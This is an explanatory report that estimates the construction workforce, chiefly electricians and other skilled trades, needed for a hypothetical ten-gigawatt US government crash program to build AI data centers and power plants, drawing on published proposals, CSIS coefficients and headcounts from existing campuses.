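# Labor, housing and materials for a government crash program to build AI compute

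## What a government crash program for AI compute would be

A crash program is a project in which a state accepts high cost and waste to finish as early as possible. The usual American example is the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs. Since 2024, one official commission and several writers have proposed or sketched something similar for artificial intelligence. Such a program would mostly build compute, meaning the chips that train and run AI models and the data centers that house and power them. As of December 2026, the United States has no crash program for AI, though private companies are building data centers very quickly, some on land leased from the government.

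Rough plans for an AI Manhattan Project tend to cover money, chips and electricity, but they usually leave out the electricians, their housing, and the copper and transformers they would install. Wartime builders ran short of all of these at some point, so their records are a fair test of the plans.

### Data centers and gigawatts

An AI data center is a large building, or a campus of them, full of computers. The computers hold specialized chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia, and fast network cables connect them. Nearly all the electricity they use becomes heat, so pumps, chillers and pipework take up much of the site. Substations and transformers outside lower the grid's voltage to what the machines can use. The site also has backup generators and, on the newest campuses, a whole power plant. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in *Racing to the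 Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that GPUs make up about half the cost of a cluster. The rest goes to power, buildings, cooling, networking and maintenance staff, and most of it pays for things that construction workers build.

The industry measures a data center's size by the electric power it can draw. One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), which Bloomberg's *SoftBank Planning Giant Ohio AI Data Center Powered by Gas* (2026) equates to the power used by roughly 750,000 homes at any given moment. Power is a better measure than chip count for estimating labor and materials, because chips keep changing while the substations, cooling and cable for a gigawatt require roughly the same work. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, draws 700 watts by itself and about 1,400 with its share of cooling, networking and storage. Analysts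 now convert newer chips into "H100-equivalents". *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) put the power per equivalent at 1,300 watts in 2023 and projected 550 watts for 2027. On those figures, a gigawatt held about 770,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 and would hold 1.8 million in 2027.

Some companies quote "IT capacity", the power that reaches the computers, which excludes cooling and electrical losses. A campus with 8 GW of IT capacity may need about 10 GW in total.

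### The Manhattan Project in outline

The US Army Corps of Engineers set up its Manhattan District in August 1942, and General Leslie Groves directed the Manhattan Project from that year until 1946. Its three main sites were the Clinton Engineer Works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium; Hanford, in Washington state, which made plutonium in the first industrial-scale reactors; and the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the bombs. The project cost nearly $2 billion, about $28 billion in 2025 prices, and employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak. More than 80 percent of the money went into building and running the plants that enriched uranium and made plutonium. The first test explosion came on July 16, 1945, a little under three years after the district was set up.

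### What the proposals count

The idea gained official standing on November 19, 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). This was the top recommendation of the 32 in its annual report. The trade outlet MeriTalk reported that the commission defined AGI as systems that match or beat human ability across all cognitive domains. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to secure priority for the project, which was the closest it came to addressing materials. It did not specify a budget or an amount of power for the program, and it did not discuss workers or housing.

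Aschenbrenner extrapolated the growth of the largest training clusters, about threefold a year, to 1 GW around 2026, 10 GW around 2028 and 100 GW around 2030. He put the cost of the 10 GW cluster in the hundreds of billions of dollars and that of the 100 GW cluster at more than $1 trillion. The 100 GW cluster would use over 20 percent of current US electricity production. He expected companies to pay for most of the spending out of AI revenue, and thought the largest cluster might take "a national consortium".

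Of all these writers, he thought hardest about heavy industry, at least when it came to fuel. He estimated that 100 GW would need about 1,200 new gas wells, which 40 rigs could drill in under a year, and about $100 billion of gas-fired power plants, which take around two years to build. He blamed the obstacles on permits, utility regulation and climate commitments, all of which he called "entirely self-made". He listed data center construction among the things that keep compute buyers busy, with longer lead times than chips. But his cost estimate included no workers except maintenance staff, and he didn't estimate how many crews the drilling rigs would need or discuss materials beyond gas, turbines and chips. These omissions are a little odd, since he opened the chapter with the physicist Niels Bohr's remark that the bomb had meant turning the whole country into a factory.

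Romeo Dean's forecast is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025. Dean expected the leading AI company to use about 10 GW by December 2027, with 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents, and all AI in the United States to use 50 GW, about 3.5 percent of the country's generating capacity. The 10 GW is the company's total, much of it rented and spread over many sites, whereas Aschenbrenner's 10 GW is a single cluster. Dean based his forecast on chip production. He judged that advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory would limit output, and he then assigned each chip a fixed amount of power and money for the data center around it. His model therefore includes the cost of buildings but not the time needed to build them, and it leaves out construction labor, housing and all materials outside the chip supply chain.

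*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Arden Berg and Anson Ho, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, describes a project with three features: the US government starts it, it consolidates private AI resources such as compute, and its spending reaches a share of GDP like that of the Manhattan or Apollo programs at their height. The broader term "national project" covers any effort that a government starts and that pools compute, private or public, under one direction. The Manhattan Project's spending peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year today, and Apollo's peaked at 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. Adjusted for inflation instead, the entire Manhattan Project cost less than a quarter of that $122 billion.

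Berg and Ho estimated the available compute in two ways, and the results roughly agreed. They calculated what Apollo-sized budgets would buy over three years, and they separately projected Nvidia's sales to American customers. The sales trend gave about 27 million H100-equivalents. They concluded that by the end of 2027 a national project could train a model with about 10,000 times the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-4.

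Their electricity estimate of 7.4 GW probably understates the capacity that a builder would need. They started from an eight-chip server that draws 10,200 watts, added 10 percent for overhead, assumed that chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, and applied a utilization factor of 0.4. Without the utilization factor, the same chips need about 18.5 GW. Dean's figure of 550 watts per chip would give 15 GW. A training run may well leave more than half of a chip's theoretical arithmetic capacity unused, but the chip still draws much of its power, and the builder has to size the transformers and cooling for the peak.

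Berg and Ho were not very worried about the generating plants. Utilities and developers already planned 8.8 GW of new gas capacity for 2027, and the government could move the orders to the front of the queue under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president rank orders and allocate materials for national defense. An earlier Epoch report had found that plants above 3 GW take around five years, and Berg and Ho expected government backing to shorten that. They assumed ample money and political support and set out to examine the physical bottlenecks, but they covered only chips and power. They did not mention labor, and they mentioned homes only once, in a footnote about requisitioned power plants, which notes that the original project was comfortable with forcing homeowners to move.

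### What the government has started

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is a federal science program. It aims to use AI to double the country's scientific productivity, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). In July 2026 the department chose 278 research projects, and the White House put federal commitments at $5 billion, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). By Berg and Ho's estimate, that is about 4 percent of one year's spending on a program the size of the Manhattan Project. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the 24 organizations with Genesis Mission collaboration agreements, but these agreements fall far short of pooling their compute under one direction.

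The government has done more on land. In April 2025 the Department of Energy identified 16 federal sites for AI data centers and aimed to have some running by the end of 2027, according to Axios' *DOE eyes 16 federal sites for possible AI data centers* (2025). Nextgov's *Energy announces first 4 AI data center sites on federal lands* (2025) lists the four it chose to start with that July as Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, the Paducah uranium plant in Kentucky, and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Projects have advanced since then, but more slowly than the department first aimed for. At Savannah River, its nuclear security agency has chosen the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1 GW data center with about 2 GW of its own generation, but this is not a final award (NNSA, 2026). At Paducah, the investor Brookfield is to develop a 1.8 GW campus and the utility NextEra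 2 GW of gas generation, with more than $100 billion of private money. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives 2031 as the completion date.

The biggest plan is for Portsmouth, another former uranium enrichment plant, in Pike County, Ohio, which was not among those four sites. The SoftBank company SB Energy plans to build a 10 GW data center and 10 GW of new generation there. Natural gas would fuel 9.2 GW of that generation, paid for with $33.3 billion of Japanese money, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). In August OpenAI leased about 8 GW of IT capacity at the site and forecast 35,000 construction jobs over a six-year buildout through 2032 (OpenAI 2026). Channel Insider's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease for 8GW Ohio AI Campus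 With Nvidia Backing* reports that the first 800 MW is due in 2028 and that later phases depend on new power, permits and financing.

The site is still mostly bare. *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an investment commentary that draws on company filings and satellite images, found cleared ground beside the first two building footprints in early November 2026 and no foundations. In a filing that month, SB Energy described the gas plants as "not yet financed or constructed".

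The armed forces are offering land as well. In March 2026 the Army provisionally chose the investment firm Carlyle to build a data center at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the operator CyrusOne to build another at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah, at about $2 billion each. The developers pay for everything and give the Army computing capacity in return for the land. 李's *以土地换算力* ("land for compute"), a Chinese account of *Financial Times* reporting, describes this exchange. In November the Army offered 25-year leases at nine more bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that the Army prefers a power plant and a data center together, will consider a power plant alone, and will reject a data center alone. Bids close on January 18, 2027.

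In nearly all of this, private firms raise the money, hire the contractors and own the result. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* describes the arrangement at Portsmouth, where SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus, OpenAI will rent it and Nvidia will supply the chips. The federal government comes closest to building something itself with the Ohio gas plants, which would belong to a vehicle that the Commerce Department owns jointly with a Japanese state-bank entity. Nobody has yet signed an agreement with SB Energy to fund them.

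### What the proposals take for granted

Underneath the proposals lie five assumptions about building, and most of their proponents never wrote them down.

One is that money buys capacity quickly. Aschenbrenner priced gas plants at under $1 billion per gigawatt, and Berg and Ho at about the same. The Portsmouth plants work out at $3.6 billion per gigawatt. That sum may cover more than the plants, but a gap this large suggests that buyers are already paying heavily for scarce equipment and labor, and that part of a larger budget would go into higher prices.

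Another is that the program can find the workers it needs. None of the four sources gives a number for this, so there is hardly any argument to assess.

The proposals also assume that the state can order what it needs. Berg and Ho point to the Manhattan Project's AAA priority rating, which obliged suppliers to fill its orders first. But the project began with a lower rating, AA-3, the same as a TNT plant in Pennsylvania, because the Army kept the higher ratings for essential weapons and reserved AAA for emergencies. A priority rating moves an order ahead of others but does not directly increase supply.

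Proposals agree less about secrecy. Berg and Ho left open how secret the program would be. Aschenbrenner wanted the clusters in the United States so that rivals could not steal the models, and any program modeled on the Manhattan Project carries some expectation of hidden sites and vetted staff. But an investment newsletter could use satellite pictures to tell its readers whether the contractor at Portsmouth had laid foundations.

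The last idea, and I think the easiest to miss, is that the program adds to what private firms are building anyway. Berg and Ho's 27 million chips are largely those that American companies would have bought if the trend continued, and their 8.8 GW of gas plants were already in the pipeline. Their project would mainly gather these in one place, and they estimate that consolidation alone would increase the compute of the largest project four- or fivefold. A government could do that with very few construction workers. It would need large numbers of them only if it wanted capacity beyond the private total, and it would then compete for them with Portsmouth and Paducah.

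### Ten gigawatts in two years

This report tests these assumptions with a ten-gigawatt example, in which 10 GW of new data centers and their own new power plants are built in two years. That size matches Dean's figure for the leading company at the end of 2027 and Aschenbrenner's for the 2028 cluster. It falls between Berg and Ho's 7.4 GW and the 15 to 18.5 GW that their chips would need at full load. The data centers would hold about 18 million H100-equivalents at 550 watts each. Aschenbrenner's 100 GW program is ten times as large, so it would also run out of workers or transformers if the smaller program did.

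The cost is within the range of the proposals. At Paducah's price of roughly $55 billion per gigawatt, which presumably includes the chips, 10 GW would cost about $550 billion, somewhat more than two years of spending at Apollo's peak share of GDP.

Portsmouth, a real project in Ohio, closely resembles the example. It has 10 GW of data center and 10 GW of generation, so a developer, a tenant and a federal department already take a project of this size seriously. The main difference is that the companies in Ohio have allowed six years rather than the two in the example.

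## How many workers a gigawatt takes

OpenAI's forecast of 35,000 construction jobs at Portsmouth is hard to use on its own because a construction job can last three weeks or six years. Labor estimates use person-years instead. A person-year is one worker's full-time work for a year, about 2,000 hours, so four people working full-time for three months each supply one person-year.

From there the arithmetic is short:

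average workers = megawatts × person-years per megawatt ÷ years of construction

peak workers = average workers × peak-to-average ratio

The usual way to read a job estimate is to divide it by the project's length in years, which gives the average workforce. NLR, the national laboratory formerly called NREL, explains in the notes to its job models that a project supporting 2,000 jobs in total would average 1,000 a year if it took two years. Halving a schedule therefore doubles the average workforce, even if crowding doesn't slow the work. The peak workforce matters more to a planner than the average because the program has to recruit and house that many people.

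### The CSIS model

The formula's coefficients come from *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a workforce study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The study uses about 5 person-years per megawatt of data center, 6 per megawatt of new generation and 0.05 for transmission. These figures cover only on-site work, so they exclude the people who build the transformers and turbines or drill the gas wells.

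CSIS set these totals first, then divided each one among ten groups of occupations. It took the split for power plants and lines from NREL's models, and the split for data centers from the mix that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports for firms that construct all kinds of nonresidential buildings. The groups include project managers, engineers and office staff, so the totals include some desk workers.

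CSIS estimated how many more skilled workers the country would need under three scenarios for AI investment, each modeled on a past boom. If AI follows the dot-com bubble and investment peaks in 2025, the country would need about 63,000 skilled workers beyond the growth already in official projections. If the boom resembles that of the personal computer and lasts until 2028, it would need more than 100,000. If AI matters as much as electrification did and building continues through 2030, it would need more than 140,000.

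A rough calculation comes close to the highest figure, 140,000 workers. That scenario adds 50 GW of generation by 2030. If 50 GW of data centers are built to match, the coefficients give 550,000 person-years, or an average of 110,000 workers over five years. A build that speeds up would need fewer workers early and more later, so 140,000 near the end is plausible.

The 50 GW figure is more doubtful. CSIS started from 80 GW and cut it because GPUs in practice are busy only about 60 percent of the time. But electricians have to do the same wiring whether or not a GPU is busy. CSIS argues that low utilization forces companies to buy more GPUs for the same service, which uses up their budgets and slows the building. That would justify some reduction, but the one CSIS made is suspiciously close to multiplying 80 by 0.6. If companies built the full 80 GW, the same ratio of workers to gigawatts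 would put the need at about 224,000 workers.

### Ten gigawatts, then a hundred

The ten-gigawatt example needs 50,000 person-years for the data centers, 60,000 for the power plants and 500 for transmission. That makes 110,500 person-years, or an average of about 55,000 workers over two years.

The peak-to-average ratio comes from a separate source, *The Real Bottleneck for Data Centers Isn't Power, It's People* (YazdanPanah, 2026), which modeled a single 64 MW building for the labor-data firm Chmura. It assumed 1.1 million hours of work over 20 months, an average of 317 workers, and estimated a peak of about 750, or 2.4 times the average.

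A campus should have a lower ratio of peak to average workers than a single building, because crews can move from one building to the next. The best test is the campus in Abilene, Texas, the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion data center program by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* (Souders, June 2026), written for Oracle, which runs the computers there, reported nearly 20 million worker hours and up to 9,000 workers on site. Construction began in the second quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Twenty million hours over two years equals 5,000 full-time workers, so the peak was 1.8 times the average.

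By those ratios, the ten-gigawatt crash program in the example would need between 100,000 and 130,000 construction workers at its peak. The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at nearly 130,000, but that included the people running the plants as well as those building them, so the crash program would probably employ more construction workers.

The same formula gives an average of about 18,000 workers for Portsmouth, which has almost the same number of megawatts to build over six years. At Abilene's ratio of peak to average, the peak would be 33,000. That is close to OpenAI's figure of 35,000, if OpenAI meant a peak. If it meant everyone who will ever work there, the company expects to need much less labor than CSIS would expect.

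Building Aschenbrenner's 100 GW would take about 1.1 million person-years. Finishing in two years would require an average of 550,000 workers and a peak of at least a million. Finishing in four years would still require an average of about 276,000, which is twice CSIS's highest estimate of the extra workers the whole country would need.

*OpenAI Says US Needs an Army of Construction Workers, Electricians* (TechRepublic, 2025) reports OpenAI's estimate that its building plans would need 20 percent of the country's current skilled trades workforce over five years. Stargate then stood at nearly 7 GW. By CSIS's coefficients, 7 GW with its own power plants would occupy about 15,000 people over five years, which would be 20 percent of a national workforce of only 77,000. The United States has far more tradespeople than that, so OpenAI must have counted a much bigger build or used a very different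 method.

### What the sites report

Abilene also provides a check on CSIS's figure of 5 person-years per megawatt. Its 20 million hours equal 10,000 person-years, and Epoch AI put the finished campus at 1.2 GW, including cooling and all other loads, which works out to 8.3 person-years per megawatt. The true figure could be a little higher, because four of the eight buildings were unfinished in April 2026 and Epoch AI did not expect completion before the third quarter. It could also be lower for the data center alone, because some of the hours may have gone into building the site's own gas generation.

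Which megawatts are counted makes a bigger difference. *Crusoe Energy's West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration* (Bernstein 2026) gives 830 MW for the first two phases, which is probably their IT capacity. Dividing the same hours by 830 MW gives 12 person-years per megawatt.

YazdanPanah's model building works out to 8.6 person-years per megawatt, very close to Abilene's figure. The building would have nearly 12 workers per megawatt at peak, but he also quotes a workforce study that puts the peak at 0.7 to 2. These figures are so far apart that at least one must measure something different.

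Headcounts at the other big sites fall in between. Related Digital (2026) had more than 1,800 tradespeople at work in Saline Township, Michigan, in August and expected the project to support more than 2,500 construction jobs. *Project Jupiter* (Pitcock, 2026) reports more than 2,700 workers in July at the campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Construction Digital's *How are Data Centres Supporting Local Construction Workers?* gives about 4,000 expected jobs each for that campus and Oracle's campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin.

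Louisiana Economic Development announced that Hyperion, Meta's campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, would employ 5,000 construction workers at peak (*Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana as Site of $10 Billion Artificial Intelligence Optimized*). Meta later counted 3,700 workers to date and expected to reach 5,000 by June 2026 (*One Year In*, 2025). Jain (2026, *Meta Hyperion AI Data Center*) puts the initial capacity at 2 GW, which would make 2.5 workers per megawatt at peak. Meta has since enlarged the plan to 5 GW, and Hochtief, the parent of the contractor Turner, expects a peak of about 7,500 workers. The Louisiana radio station KPEL reports that Meta expects the whole site to be running by 2036.

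| Site | Capacity | Peak or expected workers | Workers per MW | Years of building | Implied person-years per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | 9,000 | 7.5 | about 2 | 8.3 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | 4,000 | 3.1 | about 3 | 5 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | 2,500 | 1.8 | about 3 | 3 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | 4,000 | 1.8 | about 3 | 3 |
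| Hyperion, Louisiana | 5 GW | 7,500 | 1.5 | about 11 | 9 |

The number of workers per megawatt varies fivefold, and much of the variation comes from differences in construction time. Hyperion has few workers per megawatt because Meta is taking more than a decade to build it. The last column applies the formula in reverse, multiplying the workers by the years and dividing by Abilene's ratio of 1.8. The result is rough, especially for Hyperion, where nobody knows how many workers there will be in 2033.

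Michigan and New Mexico still come out at 3 person-years per megawatt, well below CSIS's figure. But their headcounts are forecasts, which tend to be given as "more than" some number and so may be too low. In New Mexico more than 600 workers joined in July alone, and at that pace the site would have passed 4,000 by October. In Michigan crews had worked one million hours by late August. If 2,500 people then worked ordinary full-time hours until the end of 2028, the total would reach nearly 13 million hours, or about 4.5 person-years per megawatt, though that assumes the site stays at full strength to the last day. Abilene's figure is the better guide for a crash program because it comes from hours worked on a rush job.

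Overtime complicates these comparisons because one worker can supply more than one person-year of labor in a year. In Time magazine's *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs* (Chow, 2026), an Abilene electrician said he worked 60-hour weeks, and a union electrician in Virginia said such weeks are now common on data center jobs. Someone who works 60 hours a week for 50 weeks supplies 1.5 person-years, so at that rate about 37,000 people could do the work of the example's 55,000. Relying on overtime also has drawbacks. The article reports many leg fractures, lawsuits and heat complaints, though Oracle says the Abilene site's injury rate is well below the industry's.

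Some of the work can move from the site to factories, though the factories need workers too. Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimated in *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the electrical and mechanical fit-out of an AI data hall takes about 12,000 hours per megawatt in the field. That alone is 6 person-years, more than CSIS allows for the entire data center. If the operator buys everything as factory-built modules, they expect the field hours to drop to 4,500. Subtracting the whole saving from Abilene's total would leave about 4.6 person-years per megawatt. This is optimistic, because Abilene's electrical contractor had already built 60 percent of the electrical infrastructure off site.

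### Power plants need fewer people than CSIS assumes

CSIS's figure of 6 person-years per megawatt of generation seems much too high for gas. Turbomachinery International (2026) describes a 1,425 MW gas plant in Georgia that will employ about 1,200 workers at its peak. Crews will arrive in the second quarter of 2026, and the plant will start up in 2029. Even if all 1,200 workers stayed for three years, the plant would take 2.5 person-years per megawatt. At Abilene's ratio, it would take 1.4.

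The labor needed for the largest gas plant under construction in the country is harder to estimate. Homer City Redevelopment (2026) had more than 1,000 workers on its Pennsylvania site in March 2026 and expects over 10,000 direct construction jobs, but according to a footnote, that is the five-year total for both a 4.4 GW plant and a data center campus. If those jobs are person-years, they average 2,000 workers at a time and 2.3 person-years per megawatt of generation, including the data center work. If they are individual people, some of whom stay a month, we can't calculate the average workforce or the labor per megawatt from the total.

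So CSIS's labor estimates are probably too low for data centers and too high for gas plants, but in the ten-gigawatt example the two errors nearly cancel. At 8.3 person-years per megawatt of data center and 2.5 per megawatt of gas plant, the total is 108,500 person-years, compared with CSIS's 110,500.

The differences between the two sets of coefficients no longer cancel if the power plants already exist. Under CSIS's coefficients, a program that takes over existing plants needs less than half the labor of one that builds its own, compared with about three-quarters under the site-based coefficients.

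| Case, built in two years | Person-years | Average workers | Peak at 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GW with new plants, CSIS coefficients | 110,500 | 55,000 | 99,000 |
| 10 GW with new plants, site-based coefficients | 108,500 | 54,000 | 98,000 |
| 10 GW on existing plants, CSIS coefficients | 50,500 | 25,000 | 45,000 |
| 10 GW on existing plants, site-based coefficients | 83,500 | 42,000 | 75,000 |
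| 7.4 GW with new plants, CSIS coefficients | 82,000 | 41,000 | 74,000 |
| 18.5 GW with new plants, CSIS coefficients | 204,000 | 102,000 | 184,000 |

Existing plants are rarely next to the data center. Berg and Ho suggested requisitioning power for an enlarged Abilene from plants in the region, and those they listed are between 128 and 251 miles away by road. CSIS's transmission coefficient gives 500 person-years for 10 GW, or 250 people for two years, regardless of the line's length. That may be enough for a plant beside the data center, but it is surely too low for Berg and Ho's proposal, although even ten times as many line workers would add only 4,500 person-years.

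The last two rows of the table give the number of workers needed for Berg and Ho's chips, first at their 40 percent utilization (7.4 GW) and then at full load (18.5 GW). The larger site needs two and a half times as many workers. A real builder would need closer to the larger number, because the equipment has to be sized for peak load.

### Why the electricians' share is disputed

CSIS allows about 1,800 electrician-hours per megawatt, far more than the 200 to 400 it gives for an ordinary office building but only 18 percent of the 10,000 hours in 5 person-years. *The DATA CENTER Surge*, from the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), the main electricians' union, gives a much larger figure of 45 to 70 percent, but this is the share of a data center's construction budget that goes to the electrical subcontractor.

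That range is older than the AI boom. IBEW's *A 21st Century Goldrush Inside the Race to Store the World’s Data* attributes it to two executives, Paul Mella of the electrical contractor Dynalectric and Ron Rockwood of Sabey Data Centers, a company partly owned by one of the union's pension plans. Both were well placed to know, but they also had reasons to favor a high figure. The claim had changed slightly by March 2026, when Fore (2026) reported in *A dire electrician shortage is a ‘life or death’ threat* that "electrical work" accounts for 45 to 70 percent of construction costs. Readers could easily mistake that for the electricians' share of the labor.

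The union's figure of up to 45 percent can't be all labor, because an electrical subcontract often includes a lot of expensive equipment. Electrical Wholesaling cites an estimate that electrical equipment makes up about 25 percent of a data center project. Bontigui and colleagues put the cost of a conventionally built hall at about $14.6 million per megawatt and the effective pay of a field electrician, with overtime and site premiums, at about $63 an hour. At that rate, CSIS's 1,800 hours per megawatt would cost about $113,000, less than 1 percent of the total, and three times as many hours would still be under 3 percent. Cable, conduit, overhead and the contractor's margin would have to make up the rest of the 45 percent, roughly 17 points or more. That is a large share, so the union's range may also be too high for AI halls.

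There are better sources than the budget for electricians' share of the hours. Bontigui and colleagues put it at 30 to 40 percent of all hours on a data center project. At Abilene, Bernstein reports that the electrical contractor Rosendin peaked at about 1,800 craft workers, 20 percent of the site's peak of 9,000, even though most of the electrical infrastructure came from Rosendin's own factory. At Hyperion, the local union was wondering where to find 1,000 or 2,000 electricians for a site expecting 5,000 workers, which would be 20 to 40 percent.

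CSIS's 18 percent is therefore just below the range, possibly because it comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which sorts workers by their employer's industry. Most electricians on a big site work for electrical contractors, which have a different industry code from the firms putting up the building.

The two estimates imply very different recruiting needs. On CSIS's figures, the ten-gigawatt example needs 9,000 electrician-years. At 30 to 40 percent of Abilene's hours, it needs 25,000 to 33,000 for the data centers alone.

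### Who works when

Construction Owners describes contractors on fast data center jobs bringing in about 150 tradespeople in the first week, 500 within two months, and 1,000 to 5,000 at the peak.

The early crews are mostly equipment operators and laborers, who grade the land and dig trenches, and concrete workers, who pour the foundations. Some electrical work also starts at this stage because the main cable routes run underground. In their first million hours, crews in Michigan laid 45 miles of duct, poured 25,900 cubic yards of concrete and put up 12,000 tons of structural steel. A site can look half built by then, but that million was only 4 to 7 percent of the total labor, depending on whether the campus ends up needing CSIS's hours or Abilene's.

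Ironworkers and crane crews put up the shell, though much of their work has already moved to factories. At Abilene each building used about 672 factory-made wall panels, and crews installed 15 to 20 a day. Cranes also lift the heavy equipment into place, including transformers that can weigh hundreds of tons.

The headcount climbs steeply when fit-out begins. Electricians install switchgear and backup power and run cable to racks that draw 40 to 50 kilowatts each, against 5 to 10 in a conventional data center. Pipefitters weld the chilled-water lines and, because air can't cool racks that dense, bring liquid to the servers. Sheet metal workers and insulators follow them. If Bontigui and colleagues' figure of 12,000 fit-out hours per megawatt applies at Abilene, fit-out took about 72 percent of all labor hours there based on the site's 1.2 GW of total capacity, or about 50 percent based on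 its 830 MW of IT capacity.

Commissioning needs a smaller and more specialized crew. Technicians and electricians start each system separately, then run them all together and simulate failures such as the loss of a power feed. Extra laborers wouldn't speed up the slowest part, which Bontigui and colleagues found to be checking the wiring of every panel and field device against the building's control system, often hundreds of panels with dozens or hundreds of connections each.

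Labor shortages depend on the peak workforce as well as the average. YazdanPanah compared the labor needs of his 64 MW building with the workforce of a typical Midwestern region, using the rule of thumb that an employer wants 50 potential candidates per opening. At the average of about 300 workers, only structural ironworkers and mechanical insulators fell short. At the peak of 750, electricians, pipefitters, sheet metal workers, millwrights and several other trades also came under heavy pressure.

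A builder with six years can lower the peak by staggering the buildings, so that the electricians finish one hall as the ironworkers top out the next. Two years leaves little room for that, because a conventional 50 MW building takes 18 to 24 months from groundbreaking, including 7 to 11 months of fit-out, according to Bontigui and colleagues. In the ten-gigawatt example, nearly every building would have to start at the same time and reach fit-out together. The peak ratio would then be closer to YazdanPanah's 2.4 than to Abilene's 1.8. If most of the electrical work fell within a single year, the program would need 25,000 to 33,000 electricians at once. IBEW Local 26, which covers the data center cluster in northern Virginia and has doubled in size since 2018, has about 14,700 members.

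## Where the skilled trades would come from

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest profile of the trade, *Electricians*, gives 821,000 jobs nationwide in 2025. The 10 GW example would need 3 to 4 percent of that workforce at its peak. Aschenbrenner's 100 GW on the same two-year schedule would need 30 to 40 percent.

### The present workforce

The other trades are smaller. The table below draws on the bureau's *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters*, *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers* and *Ironworkers*, and on its projections of yearly openings, which O*NET's *Browse by Industry* lists by occupation.

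| Trade | Workers | Openings a year, 2025–35 | Years to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 821,000 (2025) | 72,700 | 4–5 |
| Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters | 504,500 (2024) | 42,000 | 4–5 |
| Power-line workers | 127,400 (2024) | 10,900 | 3–4 |
| Structural ironworkers | 66,100 (2023) | 5,900 | 3–4 |
| Reinforcing ironworkers | 21,900 (2023) | 1,000 | 3–4 |

The second row overstates the number of pipefitters because the bureau counts them with household plumbers. Very small trades could run short first. YazdanPanah's model region had too few mechanical insulators even at average staffing, and the whole country has only about 1,800 openings for them a year.

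An opening is a job for someone new to the occupation, either because the job is new or because its last holder retired or changed occupations. The bureau expects the number of electricians to grow by only 75,900 over ten years, or about 7,600 a year. The other 65,000 openings a year replace the roughly 8 percent of electricians who leave the trade. About twice as many electricians leave each year as the ten-gigawatt example needs at its peak. If a program persuaded a quarter of those leaving each year to stay, it would have the electricians it needs after two years, though some leave because they can no longer do the physical work.

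In written testimony to a House committee on behalf of the Independent Electrical Contractors (IEC), Sherwood put the need at 80,000 "net new" electricians every year for a decade. That is ten times the bureau's figure for net growth, but almost exactly the 81,000 yearly openings in the bureau's previous projection. The association probably counted openings left by departing workers as growth.

The age of the workforce is a problem. CSIS put the median age of construction workers at 42 and noted that many retire in their late 50s. It gave the share over 55 as "nearly one-fifth" in one place and 25 percent in another. If even the lower share holds for electricians, about 160,000 of them would be near the end of their careers, and they include many of the foremen and master electricians a fast program would want in charge.

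### Why training takes years

An apprentice electrician learns mostly on the job, working about 2,000 paid hours a year beside a journeyman, a worker who has finished an apprenticeship and may work unsupervised. This on-the-job training takes four or five years, or 8,000 to 10,000 hours. Apprentices also take classes in electrical theory, blueprint reading, mathematics, the electrical code and safety. Most states require a licensing exam after the apprenticeship.

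Apprentices spend most of the five years learning a broad range of work, so that as journeymen they can wire a hospital, a factory or a school, find a fault in any of them, and take responsibility for the result. The length also lets the contractor recover the cost of slow early work by later employing a capable worker on less than full pay. Neither reason means that a particular task takes five years to learn.

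The number of electrical apprentices has to be estimated, because official data do not give a clean count. The contractors' group ABC, in Construction Executive's *Merit Shop Apprenticeship Program Enrollment Up 60%, Growing Faster Than Unions* (2026), estimated that registered programs in all the construction trades had about 324,000 apprentices in fiscal 2025 and that 40,000 completed. Eight states had sent incomplete data. IEC's *Merit Shop Apprenticeship Growth Accelerates, but Construction Workforce Gap Persists* gives similar ranges, and a total of roughly 700,000 apprentices across all industries. Electricians are 16 percent of apprentices, according to CC Daily's *A GAO review of registered apprenticeships* (2025), which would be about 110,000 of that total. If they finish at the same rate as other construction apprentices, registered programs produce around 14,000 new journeyman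 electricians a year.

The bureau classifies apprentices under the trade they are learning, so the 821,000 electricians already include most of those 110,000 apprentices. The number of electricians who can work alone is probably closer to 710,000.

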